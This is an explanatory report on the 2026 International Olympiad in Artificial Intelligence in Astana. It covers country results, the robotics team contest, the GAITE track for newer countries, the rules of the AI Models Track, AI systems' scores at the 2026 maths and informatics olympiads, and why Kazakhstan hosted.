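Russia's record over several years is more convincing. It won 13 golds with 16 students across Beijing and Astana, while Poland won the next most, seven, also with 16 students. Given these results and Letovo's 23-point lead in 2024, luck is an unlikely explanation for Russia's position.

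The students behind these results also changed. Two members of the 2024 team went straight to HSE University, and most of the Astana team were also about to leave school. A country that keeps winning with new students must be finding or training them well. The medals do not show which matters more, since Russia puts a lot of effort into both. Other successful countries prepare differently. Kazakhstan's team trained for a year and the Philippines' for ten months, but their results also depend on their schools, the number of keen programmers and the experience of their coaches.

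Training in machine learning seems to have mattered from the beginning. Nikita Kurlaev, who was on the 2024 Russian team, told HSE University that many teams without medals included members of, or candidates for, their countries' mathematics and informatics teams. He thought they had not spent enough time on machine learning. If he was right, the early results partly reflected which countries had started preparing first, and that advantage should shrink as others catch up. China's improvement fits this, but Russia has kept its lead over most other countries.

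The results of a team of eight are very weak evidence about the millions of pupils who were not selected, and even weaker evidence about a country's companies and laboratories. Even so, Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the AI Alliance's supervisory board, called the third win an indicator of the high level of AI development in Russia, and DKNews.kz suggested that sixth place gives Kazakhstan a benchmark for its AI education system.

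Romania finished fourth despite some of the weakest research spending in the EU and a stalled national AI agenda, according to *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (Stanciuc, 2026). The headline attributes this to "talent alone", which overstates the role of talent because the students had probably also trained for older olympiads. Such training costs little compared with a research laboratory, and a country can be very good at it without much of an AI industry.

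## The robotics team contest and the contest for newer countries

New Zealand won the Team Challenge, the robotics contest for national teams, although it was not among the top six countries by gold medals. Only the Individual Contest counts towards medals. A few delegations entered GAITE, a version of the Individual Contest that has hints and gives its own awards instead of medals.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

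The robots came from Galbot, a Beijing company whose best-known model, the G1, has two arms on a wheeled base. IOAI named the maker but not the model in its slides for national organisers, which divide the Team Challenge into four rounds.

| Round | Date | Teams | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | From 10 July | All | Preparation at home |
| 1 | 3 August | All | Five hours of programming in simulation |
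| 2 | 4–6 August | Top ten | Practice on real robots |
| 3 | 7 August | Top ten | Three-hour final on real robots at the alem.ai centre |

IOAI held an online meeting on 10 July to explain how to start. Published accounts of the week describe these rounds but not the robot's task. The task may have resembled the 2025 challenge, which had a factory theme and used robots from the same company.

A typical factory job would be to move a part from a shelf to a table. The program has to find the part in the camera picture, work out where it is in space, and plan a path for the arm that avoids the shelf. It then closes the gripper and checks that the part is there. Each of these steps can use a trained model or ordinary code.

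Starting in simulation lets all the teams work at once, and a wrong arm movement can't damage a robot. Pinehurst School, which two of the New Zealanders attend, gives the number of teams as 128 in its announcement *World Champions at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If each team had only 15 minutes on a single shared robot, the round would last 32 hours.

Ten of the 128 teams, just under 8%, reached the final, so getting there was about as hard as winning a gold medal in the Individual Contest.

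A program that works in simulation often fails on a real robot. For example, if the real camera points one degree away from where the program assumes, the estimated position of a part one metre away will be wrong by about 1.7 centimetres. A gripper with only a centimetre to spare on each side will miss it every time. Real parts also slip, and the light in a hall changes during the day. The finalists therefore needed their practice round to measure such errors and make the program tolerate them, for instance by taking another camera image just before the gripper closes.

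They had less time for this than the three dates suggest. According to IOAI's timetable, the organisers were to announce the ten finalists between 17:00 and 19:00 on 4 August, after hearing appeals, and all contestants had a six-hour medal contest on 6 August. That left a few hours in the evenings and, mainly, 5 August, which other students spent on an excursion, sport and sponsors' activities. The time spent on this may have hurt finalists' results in the second medal contest, although New Zealand's Yicheng Wang still won a bronze.

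### The final and the awards

In the final, the ten teams programmed robots and presented their solutions to an international jury, according to Astana Hub (2026). It is unclear how much the presentation counted. The 2025 general rules left the scoring of the Team Challenge to the task statement, and the organisers may have done the same in Astana.

Luck probably mattered more than in the simulation round. If the ten teams took turns on one robot, each had 18 minutes, including any time for setting up and talking to the jury. If one team's program succeeds in 80% of runs and another's in 60%, and each team gets a single run, the weaker program succeeds while the stronger one fails in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of cases. In another 56%, both succeed or both fail, and the jury has to separate them by speed, neatness or the presentation. Several robots, or several runs per team, would make the result more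 reliable.

ARKA's *Armenian schoolchildren win two bronze medals at International Olympiad on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Armenian team came fifth, behind New Zealand, Hong Kong, Puerto Rico and Spain. Pinehurst School confirms that New Zealand came first. If ARKA lists the other teams in order of rank, Hong Kong came second and Puerto Rico third.

There were also three special awards, which Safin describes:

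- New Zealand received the Best Demonstration Award for the best performance in the robotics contest.
- Hong Kong received the Creative Robot Design Award for the most creative design.
- Brazil received the AI-Native Robotics Award for the best use of "AI-native approaches".

Hong Kong's award is puzzling because the teams in the final worked with robots that a company had already designed. Astana Hub says teams built and programmed robots during the week, so there may have been a separate building activity. Or the jury may have used "design" loosely, to mean the way the robot did its job.

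Safin does not define "AI-native", but in robotics the term usually means that a trained model makes most of the decisions. For example, a model might take a camera picture and an instruction and return movements. Programmers can instead write the sequence of movements themselves and use AI only for part of the job, such as recognising objects. A separate prize for AI-native work suggests that a team could do well without it. The jury praised Brazil's approach, but Brazil did not finish in the top five.

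### From a music video to a factory

The team contest has changed more than any other part of the olympiad. In 2024, teams made a pop-song cover and video, which didn't require them to build a model, and success depended heavily on taste. The 2025 challenge, Future Factory, was much closer to engineering. IOAI describes a simulated stage followed by a final on real robots. The challenge was written by a team from Galbot and Beijing National Day School, which hosted that year's olympiad.

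According to the 2025 rules, the style of the contest changes every year, but the 2026 contest used robots again. One likely reason is that a new format would have meant a lot of extra work for the hosts, who had only four months to prepare, as Safin reports. Keeping the format also helps coaches, who can pass on what they learned. It did not obviously help Poland, which took first and third place in Beijing but did not make the top five in Astana.

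### What students can do only as a team

In the Individual Contest, a student has about two hours for each task. In the simulation round, a full team had 4 × 5 = 20 hours of work for one challenge, enough to write a much bigger program if the team divided the work well. One student might write the part that finds objects while another writes the part that moves the arm. If the first part reports positions in centimetres and the second expects metres, the arm will reach for a point 100 times too far away, even though each part passes its own tests. To prevent such mistakes, teammates have to plan together and talk, which the Individual Contest forbids.

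Under the 2025 rules, IOAI gave the team task only in English, without the translation session that precedes the individual contests. Teams could use a translation website. One member who reads English well can also explain the task to the other three.

The results suggest that the two contests reward different skills. The five countries known to be among the top six by golds (Russia, China, Poland, Romania and Kazakhstan) had ten teams between them, and none finished in the top five of the Team Challenge. If places in the Team Challenge were unrelated to strength in the Individual Contest, all ten would miss the top five about two times in three, so the result is consistent with a weak link. But this is only one contest, and Poland's success in Beijing suggests the opposite. Some strong teams may also have saved their energy for the medals.

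The medals measure each student's ability better because the team result doesn't count towards them. If the Team Challenge counted as a seventh task, all four members would get the same points, whoever wrote the program. A student just below the bronze cut-off could win a medal thanks to a teammate, while an equally good student from a country that could afford to send only two people would be much less likely to. A robot company also helped write the 2025 task, which is another good reason to keep the team result separate from the medals.

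The trophies for the best three teams can still mean a lot at home. Pinehurst School in New Zealand calls its two students "world champions", although the country would not rank first in any medal table.

### GAITE

IOAI created GAITE to help countries with little olympiad history join the main contest "on an equal footing". Entry is open to any country that wants it, without a test of how experienced it is. The conditions make it unattractive to established countries:

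- A country may send one team to GAITE, compared with two to the main contest, and cannot enter both.
- It may stay for at most five years.
- Once it moves up to the main contest, it cannot return.

A country that first entered in 2025 could therefore remain until 2029, by which time it should have a proper national selection. In the meantime, IOAI offers help with selection and a special syllabus. Countries can also register through a regional hub. Rwanda's ministries run the African hub with Smart Africa, an organisation that promotes digital development on the continent. Serbia has a hub for the Adriatic region, Brazil has one for South and Central America, and China and Japan share one for the Asia-Pacific region.

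In Beijing, the GAITE tasks on the first day were similar to the main ones, but with optional hints. The tasks on the second day were simpler, and hints were again available.

The list of authors from Beijing names separate authors for GAITE's third, fourth and fifth tasks but not for the first two, so those two were probably adapted from the main contest. The third, Resonance Elf, seems to have replaced the word-guessing task Concepts. The fourth, Combinatorial Word Segmentation, was presumably about splitting text without spaces into words, as software has to do with Chinese. The fifth was to detect synthetic speech, a kind of data that the main contest didn't use until Astana.

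In its slides, IOAI described the 2026 GAITE as the "IOAI competition + hints". Taken literally, this means that the simpler tasks on the second day had been dropped, but the phrase may just be shorthand.

A hint helps most when a task depends on an idea that a beginner is unlikely to have. In Concepts, the idea of comparing word vectors made the difference between fewer than 20 points and 67. A hypothetical hint for such a task is "Measure how close each clue is to every word on the list." The student would still have to turn the words into vectors, write the comparison and test it, which a good beginner can do in an afternoon.

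How hints affect the ranking depends on whether students lose points for using them. IOAI promised to explain this before the Beijing contest, and its general rules don't specify it. If there is no deduction, every sensible student asks for all the hints, and the contest becomes a test of carrying out a known plan. If the deduction is, say, 15 points, a student who is stuck at 16 should take a hint that is likely to lead to 67, while a student already at 60 should probably keep the points.

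GAITE had a separate scoreboard in Beijing. Its awards were called Level One, Level Two and Level Three, with the same cut-offs as gold, silver and bronze, and there were also honourable mentions. With seven full teams (28 students) and no ties, three students would receive Level One, four Level Two and seven Level Three.

### How many entered GAITE?

IOAI has not published the number of GAITE contestants in Astana, but there are three ways to estimate the number of countries. The last column compares each estimate with the olympiad's increase of 47 countries, from 61 in Beijing to 108 in Astana.

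| Basis for the estimate | GAITE countries | Share of the 47 additional countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries accredited for GAITE by 30 June | 7 | 15% |
| 128 teams in the Team Challenge, minus the 118 that JetBrains counts | 10 | 21% |
| 108 countries, minus the 95 that JetBrains and Singapore's education ministry count | 13 | 28% |

The second estimate works only if JetBrains did not count GAITE teams. Under the 2025 rules, those teams also took part in the Team Challenge, so a count of all teams would include them. The third estimate is the weakest because the figure of 95 may be out of date.

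The number of students fits the first estimate best. If the 26 or so students in AlphaGalileo's total who did not compete for medals were all in GAITE, they would almost fill seven teams of four. Thirteen countries would have had to send an average of two students each, which seems low when a team can have four. Türkiye's higher total would allow for 33 students, who would need at least nine teams, but it may include no-shows. A few countries may also have switched contests after June, since IOAI was still inviting national organisers to do so if they needed to. A reasonable guess is therefore seven to ten countries with 25 to 35 students in total.

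Even these shares of the growth are upper limits, because GAITE already existed in Beijing and the 61 countries there probably included some that had entered it. Only an increase in the number of GAITE countries could have added to the total.

Financial aid probably explains more of the increase in countries. IOAI approved 40 of 43 aid applications for Astana, more than double the previous year's number, so at least 21 more delegations received aid than in Beijing. Those 21 would account for 45% of the additional countries if none could have come without aid, but some surely could have, and some may also have been in GAITE.

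### A way in or a lower tier?

IOAI presents GAITE as support for countries still building a national olympiad, with learning materials, advice and an adapted contest. The argument for it is strongest where nobody has coached students in machine learning before. A beginner who never finds the key idea for a task ends up near the baseline, and the coach learns little from the score. With a hint, the same student may write most of a solution. The coach can then see whether the difficulty lay in the idea or the programming, and has something to teach the next team.

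GAITE does less to address the shortage of equipment. The organisers provide computers for everybody during the contest, so the shortage affects teams at home in the months before, and a special syllabus doesn't give them GPUs to practise on. Financial aid and access to the contest platform during the practice round probably help more, and countries in the main contest can get both.

One objection to GAITE is that its students make the same journey and do the same twelve hours of work for a lesser prize. AlphaGalileo reports that several universities, including Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Ateneo de Manila, consider IOAI medals in admissions or scholarship decisions. An admissions office that has never heard of a Level One award may value it less. GAITE also gets less attention. Safin's account of the results, for example, covers the individual podium and the robotics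 prizes but not GAITE.

This is a loss for an unusually good student from a new country, because the country chooses the contest. If the Philippines' organisers had been more cautious and chosen GAITE for their debut, none of their four medallists would have received a medal. Cyprus, also new, sent eight students, according to Politis' *Cyprus Wins Four Bronze Medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026), and GAITE would have had room for only four of them.

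These examples are a little misleading, since the Philippine students had months of coaching and a software company organised the Cypriot team. A team with a volunteer teacher and no budget for training would probably have finished in the bottom half of the main contest, without a medal.

Most newcomers still seem to prefer the main contest. By the end of June, IOAI had accredited 124 countries and territories for it and only seven for GAITE. Burundi, Cabo Verde, Chad, Comoros, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Togo, which all have short records at the older olympiads, had registered for Astana. Since there are eight of them, at least one must have been in the main contest at that point. Some organisers may not have known much about GAITE, but others presumably wanted their students to have even a small chance at a medal.

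The five-year limit keeps GAITE from becoming a permanent second division, but the ban on returning is harder to defend. A team changes almost completely every year or two, so a country might move up because of one excellent group of students and then have to enter beginners in the main contest. A careful organiser will therefore wait longer than necessary, and the best students of those years will miss their chance at a medal. Letting a country return once would remove much of this risk, and the five-year limit would still prevent any country from staying permanently.

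GAITE students have a separate scoreboard, but under the 2025 rules they compete in the Team Challenge for the same trophies as Russia and China, and without hints. A new country with four students who work well together could reach the Team Challenge final years before it wins its first medal.

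## The separate track for AI systems

AI systems could also attempt the students' tasks, in a competition with its own ranking and awards. IOAI published detailed rules for this AI Models Track, which it also calls IOAI². As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published the entrants, the ranking or the jury's report, so it is unknown how well AI did on the Astana tasks. Results are available for the summer's mathematics and informatics olympiads, where the best AI systems matched or beat the best students.

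### Who could enter

IOAI opened the track to all AI models, including internal models that companies had not released. Each organisation could enter up to three models, at most one of them internal. The first entry was free and each additional one cost €25,000, but sponsors of the olympiad also got their second entry free. Entrants did not have to travel to Astana.

A language model on its own only produces text. To build a machine-learning model, it needs a *harness*, software that lets it run code, read the results and continue working. The entrants were therefore AI systems. IOAI defines an AI system on its website as a model together with its harness and the way the work is organised, for example among several copies of the model. Two companies could enter the same open model with different harnesses and get very different results.

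Large companies could enter more systems than small ones. A company with fewer than 500 employees counted as one organisation, and so did a university laboratory under one professor. In a larger company, each business unit with its own vice-president counted separately. A company with ten such units could enter 30 systems, ten of them for free. Ten systems from one company could therefore push the next company's best system down to eleventh place in the ranking.

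Each organisation could also nominate one person for the jury, subject to IOAI's approval. Outside experts on AI systems are useful because the regular jury deals with students. But these jurors would be judging their own employers' competitors. IOAI limited the risk of bias by leaving binding decisions to its board and scientific committee.

### From the starting prompt to the last submission

The sessions on 4 and 6 August were to begin at the same time as the students' rounds, with three tasks and six hours each. Under the rules and the instructions on IOAI's website, a session works like this:

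1. IOAI releases the tasks on Kaggle, and a human operator starts the system with a short prompt that IOAI supplies.
2. The system reads the tasks, writes code and tests it on the organisation's own computers.
3. It submits the code to Kaggle itself, up to 50 times per task. Kaggle runs each submission on standard hardware with one GPU and returns a score.
4. If the system stops, the operator may enter a "continuation" prompt, again supplied by IOAI. The operator may also watch the output and restart a service that has failed.
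5. Within 30 minutes of the end of the session, the system hands in a short report on how it approached each task.

The fixed prompts prevented operators from giving their systems hints such as "try comparing word vectors", which was the decisive idea in the Beijing task Concepts. An organisation could still give its system general advice on machine-learning contests beforehand, as long as it declared any human-written prompts.

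The limit of 50 submissions per task is generous. IOAI's target was under 30 minutes per submission, so a system that used all its submissions on three tasks could need up to 75 hours of computing. To finish within the six-hour session, Kaggle would have to run 12 or 13 submissions at once for that entrant alone.

Scoring everyone on one GPU prevents a company from winning with a solution that only a data centre could run. Entrants could still use unequal computing power before submission, because IOAI set no limit on the hardware that ran the AI system. One entrant could try ideas on a single machine while another tried hundreds of ideas at once.

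Entrants had to declare such advantages. The list covers internet access, search tools, code execution, private tools, multiple agents and the use of libraries, including disallowed ones. In Beijing, students could open only a handful of websites, while an AI system could apparently search the web if it declared this, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the two.

IOAI also asked for each system's cost in dollars, time per attempt, and number of input and output tokens. It planned to use these figures to help separate systems that tied on quality. The cost figures are also useful on their own, because spending more does not guarantee a better result. In Vals AI's tests of language models on informatics-olympiad problems, a model called Inkling scored 14.94% at a cost of $1.71, while Inkling 2 Mini scored 11.61% at a cost of $2.46.

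### Checking the runs

Within 24 hours of a session, each organisation was to receive a private percentile for each task, showing where its system stood among the AI entrants. After the second session it could not withdraw, but it had 48 hours to decide how to appear in the ranking. It could use its own name and have the result checked, or use a pseudonym and give up any chance of an award.

An organisation that wanted its result checked then had to send in the execution traces of both sessions. These are timestamped logs of all the model's inputs and outputs, including its instructions, the code it ran and the tools it called. A jury member could compare the log with the submissions on Kaggle and look for steps the system did not take itself. If a much better program appeared at 13:40 with no earlier work on it in the log, a human might have written it.

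The logs could contain trade secrets, so IOAI promised to show them only to the jury members assigned to check them. The organisations prepare the logs themselves and may remove details such as their computers' addresses. An organisation determined to cheat could probably forge a log, but the log would have to match dozens of submissions whose times and contents Kaggle had recorded.

### Where the rules and the website differ

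The rules and the website give different answers to several questions that an entrant would have cared about.

| | Rules | Website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of registration | 15 July | 27 July, after an expression of interest by 20 July |
| Award | Certificate at gold, silver or bronze level | Gold, silver or bronze medal, and an invited talk at a symposium |
| Internal models | Ranked, but not eligible for an award | Welcome, with no mention of this exclusion |
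| Evidence for an award | A result the jury can reproduce independently | Execution traces |
| Pseudonyms | Not mentioned | Allowed |

IOAI's *Rules & Format* page, which introduces the rules, allows updates before the event if they do not substantially change the format. The later registration deadline looks like such an update, but the difference in awards is harder to explain that way. Under the rules, the certificates are separate from the main ceremony, which suggests that IOAI wanted to keep them apart from the students' medals. The website, however, offers "official IOAI Gold, Silver, and Bronze medals".

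Under the rules, an unreleased model could at best be ranked for reference, but someone who read only the website would expect it to win a medal if the traces were in order. This difference could decide whether entering was worthwhile for a company with such a model.

### No published results

Under the rules, the results would have come by about 21 September. Anyone could submit solutions for three weeks from 10 August, and the committee, the jury and the board then had up to a week each. The website's timetable is looser, with awards due within four weeks of an organisation submitting its traces.

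In early December, IOAI's home page had photographs from Astana and plans for Singapore but no results from the AI track. No company seems to have announced that it took part. In late July the website mentioned interest from "several major AI labs" but named none, and an expression of interest was not binding. The number of systems that ran is unknown.

The submissions from the public are missing too. They were due by the end of August, but IOAI had given itself until about 19 September to release the tasks and data. People could take part only if IOAI released the tasks early or gave them access on Kaggle.

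The absence of published results could be due to slow checking, a lack of entrants or a decision to publish everything later. It is not evidence that the AI systems did well or badly.

### What a percentile can show

Even a complete ranking would not show whether the AI systems were better than the students. A student's score in the Individual Contest depends, at least under the Beijing rules, on the best student's result and the committee's own solution, while an AI system's score depends on the best AI system's result.

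The next table shows why this matters, using invented numbers for one task. The baseline solution has an accuracy of 0.60, and the best student reaches 0.90 and gets 100 points. Three AI systems take part in each of two scenarios, a weak year and a strong year. The calculation assumes that the AI scale also starts at the baseline, which the rules do not specify.

| System | Weak year: accuracy | Weak year: points on the students' scale | Strong year: accuracy | Strong year: points on the students' scale | Points on the AI scale in both years |
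| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.72 | 40 | 0.96 | 120 | 100 |
| B | 0.69 | 30 | 0.87 | 90 | 75 |
| C | 0.66 | 20 | 0.78 | 60 | 50 |

The best system scores 100 in the AI track in both years, even though it is far behind the best student in the weak year and well ahead in the strong year.

IOAI plans to publish only percentiles, not even these points. A percentile gives the order of the systems but not the distance between them. System B would have the same percentile whether it scored 51 points or 99. With only three entrants, a percentile would also look much more precise than it is.

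IOAI reserved the comparison between AI systems and students for itself and promised to state it only "in bounded form", which might mean a sentence such as "the best system would have won a medal". It may want to avoid headlines about AI beating students, and one of the track's principles is that AI will "never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". Others can make the comparison once they have the tasks, the data and the students' raw results.

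Pseudonyms make the named results look better. Suppose ten systems have percentiles of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, with an average of 50. If the three lowest use pseudonyms, the average of the named ones rises to 65. The pseudonymous systems stay in the ranking, so readers can still see that three organisations preferred not to be named. But even a company with an excellent result might choose a pseudonym because it does not want to hand over its traces.

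The ban on withdrawing is an important strength of the AI track. A company that tests its own system in private can announce only the good results. In the AI track, it has to commit before it sees the tasks, and its result counts towards the ranking regardless. The tasks are also new, so no model can have learned the solutions from the internet. This second advantage will not apply when later models are tested on the published tasks.

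A single run per system is a weakness, because an AI system may choose a good approach in one run and a bad one in the next. To account for this, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which compares seven leading models on 36 research and engineering tasks, had each model attempt each task three times, 756 runs in all. It also gave all the models the same harness, so the harness can't explain why one model did better than another. In the AI track, a win could come from the model, the harness or the amount of computing, and only the declarations would help to distinguish between them.

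### Full marks in mathematics

AI systems entered the 2026 mathematics olympiad in Shanghai under similar conditions, and those results are public. Two Chinese companies reported perfect scores of 42 points, Huawei with its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) with its model dots-note-3.0, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

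The organisers gave companies the problems after the students had finished, set a time limit and graded the solutions. This is stricter about secrecy than IOAI's plan, which gave companies the tasks while students were still working on them.

In 2024, a Google system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking two to three days. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In 2026, a perfect score no longer required a system built for the contest. Huawei used an agent specialised for competitions (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*), but Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

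NVIDIA's official entry did less well, but *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes its methods in detail. The system scored 30 points, one more than the gold-medal cut-off. It used three versions of the same language model and began each problem with 384 attempts at a proof. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. If no proof was accepted, it tried again using the most promising proofs and the criticisms of them, for up to eight rounds.

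The whole run used about 4,800 GPU-hours, which would take a student with one GPU 200 days. The system had found all six proofs it submitted within about the first 1,464 GPU-hours, so most of the run brought no benefit.

The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own judges had estimated a total of about 32 points because they scored the two weak proofs too high. A separate group of AI judges made the same mistake. Extra computing time is of limited use if the system cannot detect its incorrect proofs.

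### Beating the best student in informatics

Another NVIDIA system outscored every student at the 2026 informatics olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600. The cutoff for a gold medal was 361.12, and the best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports.

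Two years earlier, an OpenAI system had done only about as well as the average contestant. In 2025 another would have come sixth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

The NVIDIA team ran its system during the contest, before the problems became public. The system had the same five hours per day as the students, no internet access and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

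The team had trained a large language model on worked solutions to past programming problems. During the contest, the system worked on each problem in five rounds:

- In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs, picked ten that behaved differently from one another and submitted them.
- The olympiad's server returned a score for each part of the problem. The system used these scores, along with its best programs so far, to write the next 200.
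- In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs, tested them on inputs it had made up itself and submitted the ten best.

That makes 1,800 programs for every problem, more than any student could write, and the system needed up to 760 GPUs to produce them. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits but unequal resources.

The result also depended partly on luck. The team later repeated the contest five times with a simpler version of the method, which scored 521.72 on average, clearly better than Xu, the best student. But the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the worst run would have finished just behind Xu.

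### How building a model differs

An AI system's good results at the mathematics and informatics olympiads do not establish how well it would do at the AI olympiad, because the tasks there give it different kinds of feedback.

| | Mathematics | Informatics | Artificial intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | Written proof | Program | Code that trains or uses a model |
| Marking | Graders look for gaps in the argument | The program has to pass hidden tests | A measurement on hidden data |
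| Feedback during the contest | None | Exact score for each part of the problem | Provisional score, partly down to luck |
| Best possible result | Complete proof | Program that passes every test | Unknown |

Feedback helped NVIDIA's informatics system a lot. On the 2025 problems, the standard version of its method averaged 343.9 points after one round of ten submissions and 502.0 after five rounds. The AI Models Track also allows 50 submissions per task, so a system could use the same five rounds of ten.

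An AI system would gain less from many submissions in a model-building task than in informatics, where a program that passes all the tests for one part of a problem keeps those points. A model's slightly higher provisional score may be luck, and a system that keeps the best of 1,800 versions will pick a lucky one more often than a student who tries ten.

Trying a version also takes longer, because training a model can take ten minutes, while a typical olympiad program runs in seconds. At ten minutes each, 1,800 versions would need 300 GPU-hours per task, or 900 for a session of three tasks. A company with 760 GPUs has 4,560 GPU-hours in a six-hour session, so it could train all of these versions even if it reserved most of that time for the language model. A student with one GPU could complete 36 such runs in the same six hours.

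Human insight should therefore matter more when experiments are slow, though this effect should be smaller against an opponent with a data centre. Its value also depends on the task. In Concepts, a system that tries many different approaches might well find the decisive idea quickly. A task that needs patient adjustment of a single model might suit AI even better.

Researchers have built tests for this kind of work outside the olympiad. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks taken from research papers. An AI system gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours on a powerful GPU, compared with an average of two hours per task in Astana. The scale runs from the worst result of any AI system to the best result researchers had published when the test came out. A system's score therefore shows how close it is to the best human-led work, unlike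 a percentile in the AI track.

AIRS-Bench also treats improvements differently from the olympiad. It first converts each result *s* to

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|,

where *s_opt* is the best result that is possible in theory. If that is an accuracy of 1, then 0.90 becomes 1 and 0.99 becomes 2, so the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth as much as the step from 0 to 0.90. On the olympiad's scale it would be worth a tenth as much. The AIRS-Bench scale makes sense for research, where removing nine out of ten remaining errors is a big achievement. With a few hundred test photographs, though, the difference between 0.99 and 0.995 might be a single photograph.

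The closest comparison from the summer of 2026 may be the finals of AtCoder, a leading programming contest. One of its two divisions sets a problem with no known best answer, and contestants spend the contest raising their score, much as they do at the AI olympiad. OpenAI's system came second there in 2025. In 2026, the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans, but the system won by a wide margin, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho, a leading competitor in such contests, guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

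This makes it hard to argue that open-ended scoring alone protects human contestants. But AtCoder's problems do not usually involve training a model on examples, so they lack the slow experiments and unreliable provisional scores that a system would have faced in Astana.

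## Why Kazakhstan hosted, who paid and what they hoped to gain

Abu Dhabi was due to host the 2026 olympiad, but Astana took over a little more than four months before it began. Kazakhstan's government used the week to present its AI plans to visitors from 108 countries and territories. The money came from entry fees, sponsors and the Kazakh state, but nobody seems to have published how much came from each.

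### The move from Abu Dhabi

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence was originally due to host the olympiad on the same August dates, according to IOAI's *2026 United Arab Emirates*. IOAI (2025) announced in late November that registration was open, so countries that took the early discount paid for what was then planned as a week in the United Arab Emirates.

The olympiad's chair, Elena Marinova, announced on 21 March that IOAI and the university had decided to move the event after "recent developments in the Middle East" (IOAI, 2026). She called the move a precaution and gave no details of the danger. Other organisers made similar decisions that year. The International Powerlifting Federation moved its June world championships from the Emirates to Lithuania, and the wrestling world championships moved from Bahrain to Astana, according to The Astana Times' *Astana Selected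 to Host 2026 Wrestling World Championship*.

Marinova named several reasons for choosing Kazakhstan: safety, ease of travel, government support, an experienced local team and the chance to keep the dates. She supported the safety claim with official travel advice, including the US State Department's Level 1 rating, its mildest. Most visitors could get a visa quickly online. The dates mattered because the informatics olympiad was due to start in Tashkent a week later, and some students and coaches are involved in both.

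The local team was the Competitive Programming Federation, which had already staged the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The university in Abu Dhabi remained a partner of the olympiad.

### What four months had to cover

The organisers had 134 days between the announcement and the teams' arrival. By April they had chosen the two main venues, the Kazakh National University of Sports and the AI centre alem.ai. The sports university had a large hall, a canteen and a football pitch on one site, which probably saved a lot of work. The organisers chose a bigger venue, the QazExpo Congress Center, for the opening ceremony, and IOAI announced the choice in May. The schedule included an hour and a half to take everyone there.

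Delegations that needed financial help had little time. The first application deadline was 31 March, ten days after the move, and IOAI's *Financial Aid 2026* required teams to book tickets and show proof of visa approval in May.

On 30 June, five weeks before the start, IOAI told national organisers that the jury's tickets were ready and that 125 applicants had filled in the visa form, but it still had no final prices for special room requests. It promised only that they would cost less than €100 per person per night. Without a final price, a school that needed to approve a budget before the summer holidays would have had difficulty doing so.

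Marinova later praised the speed of the preparations and said that local companies had offered help as soon as IOAI chose Kazakhstan. Government agencies and hundreds of volunteers also helped the organisers, Safin reports.

### Tokayev's speech and the policies behind it

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev opened the olympiad on 3 August with a speech that the Kazakh newspaper Время (2026) quotes at length in *Токаев принял участие в церемонии открытия Международной олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту*. He told the students that their knowledge could lead to new solutions in medicine, education and ecology. In the policy part of the speech, which was mostly about Kazakhstan, he described AI as a tool for managing the state, the economy and business, and linked the olympiad to his aim of a fully digital state within three years.

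He had set that aim in his annual address the year before, so the three years end in 2028. He described naming 2026 the Year of Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence as a step towards that goal, and said the new constitution, in force since 1 July, also commits the country to development based on innovation.

The table separates measures already in place from targets. It also draws on Pokidaev and on Birbayeva's *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (2026).

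| Area | In place by August 2026 | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | A themed year and a constitution that mentions innovation | A fully digital state by 2028 |
| Training | AI in university curricula | One million people trained in AI over five years |
| Research and computing | Alem.ai, open since October 2025, and the region's first advanced AI supercomputers | Wider commercial use of AI |

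Some entries in the middle column are more substantial than others. A supercomputer can run experiments as soon as it opens, while a themed year commits the government to very little. The main target is hard to check because Tokayev did not define "fully digital state" in the speech. Three weeks after the olympiad, the government presented an action plan for its "Digital Qazaqstan" strategy, which, according to the research institute ISSAI (2026), runs through 2029, a year past the deadline.

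Kazakhstan has about 20 million people, so the training target would cover one in twenty of them, at a rate of 200,000 a year. The programme is for students, civil servants, businesses and the wider workforce, and for many of them a short course in using AI tools may count. An olympiad contestant spends a year or more learning to build models, so the number of people trained will be a poor measure of how many can build them.

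Tokayev also cited Kazakhstan's 24th place among 193 countries in the United Nations index of electronic government. As Pokidaev points out, the ranking reflects the country's established strength in digital public services. A state can offer such services, such as passport renewal by phone, without having any AI researchers.

The minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, said the government's hope for the olympiad was for young Kazakhs to create AI technologies, "not merely to use" them. He saw the number of countries represented in Astana as a sign of how global the competition for talent had become.

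The foreign team leaders were also an audience for Kazakhstan's AI strategy. The programme on IOAI's event page listed a tour of alem.ai and a session on the strategy for them on 6 August, while their students worked on the second set of tasks.

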